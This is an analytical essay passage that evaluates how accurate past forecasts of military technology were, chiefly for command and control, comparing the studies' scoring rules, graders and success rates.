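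They also offered two more generous measures. Assessors rated 66 of the 81 statements, or 81 per cent, at least half true, and 72, or 89 per cent, pointed to a direction in which researchers had made significant progress and were still investing. The second measure has little value as a test of foresight. DARPA's 1983 plan for battle management would meet it, because a field can attract funding and make real progress for decades without producing what the forecaster promised.

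Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for NATO's staff college in Rome, put the accuracy at "76% or better" and recommended such forecasts to the alliance's research managers. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, published by the same college, argued that the available evidence was inadequate for forecasting land warfare. The two positions are compatible, since an army can correctly predict that a drone will exist without knowing much about how it will change a battle.

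### What the sixteen command statements claim

The 0.81 for command and control depends on what the sixteen statements were about. They divide among the six functions of command as follows.

| Function | Statements | What they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and combine information | 10 | A data warehouse; sensors networked into one real-time picture; software that assembles a mosaic from masses of data; updates every 20 seconds; links down to the individual soldier; links on the move; drones as a backup for satellites; combined displays in a gunship; a display in the helmet; no capacity for imagery |
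| Identify targets | 1 | Every enemy platform on a screen, with details at a click |
| Propose courses of action | 0 | |
| Choose | 1, arguably | Systems that hover over a force and call for fire within seconds |
| Issue orders | 3 | Attacks ordered by clicking on icons; target data passed straight to weapons; a network of sensors and weapons that outranges the enemy |
| Monitor | 0 | |
| No particular function | 1 | Computers widely used on the battlefield |

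A few of these statements could go in another row. Frequent updates, for example, help with monitoring as well as collecting. But none of them describes a machine that works out what the enemy intends, draws up a plan, compares plans or notices that one is failing. The hovering systems come closest to an automated decision, because a call for fire within seconds leaves a person little time to approve it.

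The 0.81 therefore reflects good predictions of shared maps and the links that feed them. Newman's article, published 21 years before Project Maven began, described a commander clicking on an enemy icon to see drone footage and directing attacks the same way, which is a fair description of the Maven Smart System. But the score cannot show whether anyone could foresee machines that plan, because none of the statements on the list predicted them. The sixteen statements total about 13 points, so adding four failed predictions about the harder jobs in DARPA's plan, such as ranking the enemy's intentions, would have lowered the average to 0.65, the same as for the physical technologies.

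Some of the correct forecasts were also fairly safe. The Army tried out shared maps in a brigade's vehicles in March 1997, within about a year of three of the five sources, so forecasting such maps for 2020 meant predicting that a working prototype would mature in two decades.

Kott and Perconti left out technologies specific to naval or air operations because their expertise was in ground warfare. Their study therefore does not cover carrier defense or air strike planning, the command problems that DARPA and the Air Force worked on hardest.

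### The pictures that got through

In one of the sixteen statements, a pessimistic one, O'Hanlon predicted in his book that networks would not have the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield. That looked right in 2003, when a 50-megabyte photograph would have taken an hour and three-quarters to send over the 64,000-bit-per-second link that carried vehicle positions in Iraq. At ten million bits per second, an ordinary speed for a mobile phone in 2020, the same photograph takes 40 seconds. American ground troops were watching drone video on portable receivers within a few years of the invasion, and Ukrainian soldiers now open the Delta map on their phones.

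Under Kott and Perconti's rule, one working system anywhere by 2020 makes such a statement false, so the statement should account for one of the three points the command category lost. The prediction that commanders would see every enemy platform probably accounts for another, if the assessors took "every" literally.

O'Hanlon's usual caution served him well elsewhere but led to this mistake. The laws of physics stop light and radio waves from passing far through water, and no amount of investment will change that. By contrast, only the equipment limited network capacity in 2000, and that capacity had been rising for years.

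### What the marks leave out

Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' qualifications before grading, although O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length. A forecaster who gave a technology one chance in three got the same grade as one who was sure of it. This was harsh on cautious forecasters when a technology failed and generous to them when it succeeded. The grades therefore don't measure whether the forecasters knew how much to trust their own predictions.

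All ten assessors were civilian employees of the US Army with doctorates and 20 to 30 years' experience. They knew the technology well, but they also led research of the kind they were grading, and the study concludes in favour of using forecasts to guide such research. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists reasons why American military institutions tend to expect too much of new equipment, including a "can-do" culture and managers who overstate their programmes to win money. Nothing in the study shows that the assessors were biased, and their marks agreed fairly well, but colleagues can share the same error. A few officers who had used the equipment would have been a good check.

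The forecasts were graded about two years early, in 2018 or before, which mostly worked against the forecasters. In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan destroyed large numbers of Armenian tanks and guns with armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. Three of the five sources had predicted weapons of roughly this kind. Early grading could also have counted a forecast that something would not exist by 2020 as correct, even if it appeared in the last two years.

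Kott and Perconti thought their study's most serious limitation was that it did not count technologies the sources had failed to predict. A rough count for command is possible by starting from the systems of 2026. The sources predicted the shared picture, drone footage, orders sent from a screen and, elsewhere on the list, software that recognises targets. The list does not mention language models, software that ranks the weapons for a target, which Maven does routinely, or software that drafts whole courses of action, as in the Air Force's 2025 trials. The sources may have predicted some of this in wording too vague for Kott and Perconti to keep, but their list of testable claims misses the functions in which machines have advanced most since 2020.

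### The Army's own forecast, marked C

An older Army forecast did much worse when similar graders assessed it. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, finished a study for the Army called STAR21 (Strategic Technologies for the Army of the Twenty-First Century). It looked about 15 years ahead in most fields and about 30 in a chapter on basic research. For a 2008 National Defense University review, *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox asked senior Army scientists to sort 104 topics into five groups.

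The topics divided almost evenly between "about right", overestimated, wrong and missed entirely, with only a few underestimated. The overall grade was C. Excluding the missed topics, about a third of what STAR21 predicted was right. These graders also worked for the Army, which suggests that working for the Army does not explain the high marks in the 2018 study.

The section on computing, AI and robotics also got a C, from Lyons and one colleague. Its forecast of battlefield networks was right, and its treatment of speech and natural language was satisfactory. Expert systems had not progressed as predicted, and neural networks, programs that learn from examples, had not caught on, "at least not in the Army". STAR21 had also forecast a special computer language for controlling battles, but the reviewers found no progress on it. Scientists elsewhere in the review judged that automatic target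 recognition and methods for combining data from different sensors had advanced more slowly than expected.

The misses were more serious. STAR21 did not anticipate the World Wide Web, and the reviewers found nothing in its computing section about cyber security or about staffs receiving more messages than they could read, a problem that directly affects headquarters. STAR21 did foresee an explosion of information, but Lyons and colleagues concluded that it underestimated the problem of saturation and overestimated the likely solutions.

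Several of the 2008 verdicts are now out of date. Neural networks underlie Maven's vision software and every large language model, and automatic target recognition is in routine use. STAR21 was right about these technologies, but its dates were at least a decade too early. It was wrong about expert systems, and Maven's users question their data in ordinary English without a battle language. A grader in 2026 would probably give the AI section a B for foreseeing the technology and a lower grade for the dates.

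### O'Hanlon marks his own book

O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, graded his own book's forecasts for 29 kinds of technology. In 2000 he had sorted them by how much he expected each to improve by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of a few per cent to a couple of tens of per cent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they could not attempt before. He had written the book to challenge people like Admiral Owens, who thought that progress in computers was spreading to the rest of warfare.

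| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Revised in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 (computer hardware, computer software) | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate; robotics up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Missiles, and radar and radio sensors, up to high |

Of the 29 ratings, 19 stood, or 66 per cent. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon called his estimates "mostly correct", and his main argument was right, since most military technology did advance slowly. But he got all eight of the "high" ratings wrong, and somebody who had written "moderate" beside every entry would have matched 24 of his 29 revised ratings, or 83 per cent. That forecaster would have missed computers and robotics, which changed military command the most. When most things change slowly, someone can score well by predicting moderate change every time, which is a reason to be wary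 of every figure in these studies.

O'Hanlon attributed his error on robotics to examining technologies one at a time. Small, cheap processors made drones far more capable, and the hunt for al-Qaeda after 2001 gave the armed forces a strong reason to use them. He also did not foresee how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them. He thought this vulnerability might be the most consequential development of the period.

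In 2000 he had rated progress in radio and laser communications as high, but in 2018 he cut both ratings to moderate because the Army still used many of its old radios and lasers had not become common on the battlefield. The book was therefore too optimistic about military radios, although its failed prediction about imagery was too pessimistic about what networks would carry. Much of the capacity that soldiers use today comes from commercial satellites and phones, which a study of military radios would not cover.

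His doubts about armour held up better. In his 2000 book, published early in the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, he found that trends in engines and armour did not support replacing heavy tanks with light vehicles.

| Claim | Deadline | Kind of reasoning | Grade at the deadline | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks link the battlefield (STAR21, 1992) | 31 December 2007 | Expert judgement | Right | Right |
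| Neural networks become useful to the Army (STAR21) | 31 December 2007 | Expert judgement | Wrong | Right but late |
| Expert systems become much more capable (STAR21) | 31 December 2007 | Expert judgement | Wrong | Wrong |
| Commanders see every enemy platform and can click for details (Newman, 1996) | 31 December 2020 | Expert judgement | Partly right | Partly right |
| Commanders direct attacks by clicking on icons (Newman, 1996) | 31 December 2020 | Expert judgement | Partly right | Right |
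| Networks cannot distribute imagery on the battlefield (O'Hanlon, 2000) | 31 December 2020 | Technical limits | Wrong | Wrong |
| Progress in computer hardware and software is revolutionary (O'Hanlon, 2000) | 31 December 2020 | Extending a measured trend | Right | Right |
| Progress in robotics is high but not revolutionary (O'Hanlon, 2000) | 31 December 2020 | Expert judgement | Partly right | Partly right |

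### Why the success rates differ so much

Two studies that covered all kinds of technology, civilian and military, found much lower success rates. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, assessed 100 innovations that the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. Eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and Albright accepted those with an average rating of "Okay" or better. Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the exercise, reports that about 45 per cent passed. The four best forecasts included pervasive business use of computers, while the four worst included cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence and long human hibernation.

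Forecasts about computers and communications were about 80 per cent right, while those in each of the other eight fields, including defence, were 50 per cent right or less. Albright attributed the difference to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967 and then continued. This explanation also fits Kott and Perconti's results. Link capacity and processor prices can be plotted over time, but in the 1990s nobody had a measure of how well a machine proposed courses of action, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

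Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser notes that if they meant they expected that share to come true, they were hugely overconfident. The confidence of Kott and Perconti's forecasters can't be checked in this way, because the study removed the qualifications from their forecasts.

The lowest figure comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 per cent of longer ones. A related study for the Pentagon shows how much work this grading takes. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents,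 found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to verify 1,055.

Most of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues allowed a margin of 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. O'Hanlon predicted that computers would be widely used on the battlefield by 2020, a horizon of 20 years, so the window ran from 2014 to 2026. American units went into Iraq with a networked map in their vehicles in 2003, eleven years before the window opened, so the prediction fails this rule as too pessimistic. It gets full marks under Kott and Perconti's rule, which asks only whether the technology existed by 2020.

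Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, so early arrivals were common. If half of the 86 per cent of long-range forecasts that failed did so because the event came early, counting early arrivals as successes would raise the success rate from 14 to 57 per cent. This estimate is rough because it assumes the split was the same at every horizon, but the increase would close about two-thirds of the gap.

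The two studies' forecast horizons also hardly overlap. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, while nearly all of Kott and Perconti's looked 20 years or more ahead. The 14 per cent figure is therefore not evidence about forecasts as long as Kott and Perconti's.

Partial credit explains little of the overall score. Kott and Perconti's assessors gave 71 of the 81 statements a final mark of either 0 or 1, and only 15 statements fell below 0.5. At least 56 statements, or 69 per cent, must therefore have received full marks.

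Fye and colleagues otherwise agree with the other studies. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. Of nine features they examined, including the type of publication and the maturity of the technology, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when events would happen, though experts were best at identifying events that eventually happened.

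None of these studies measured how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better than an informed reader would have. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which 13 of 18 predictions, or 72 per cent, proved right after 30 years. Each prediction was that something would or would not happen, so guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.
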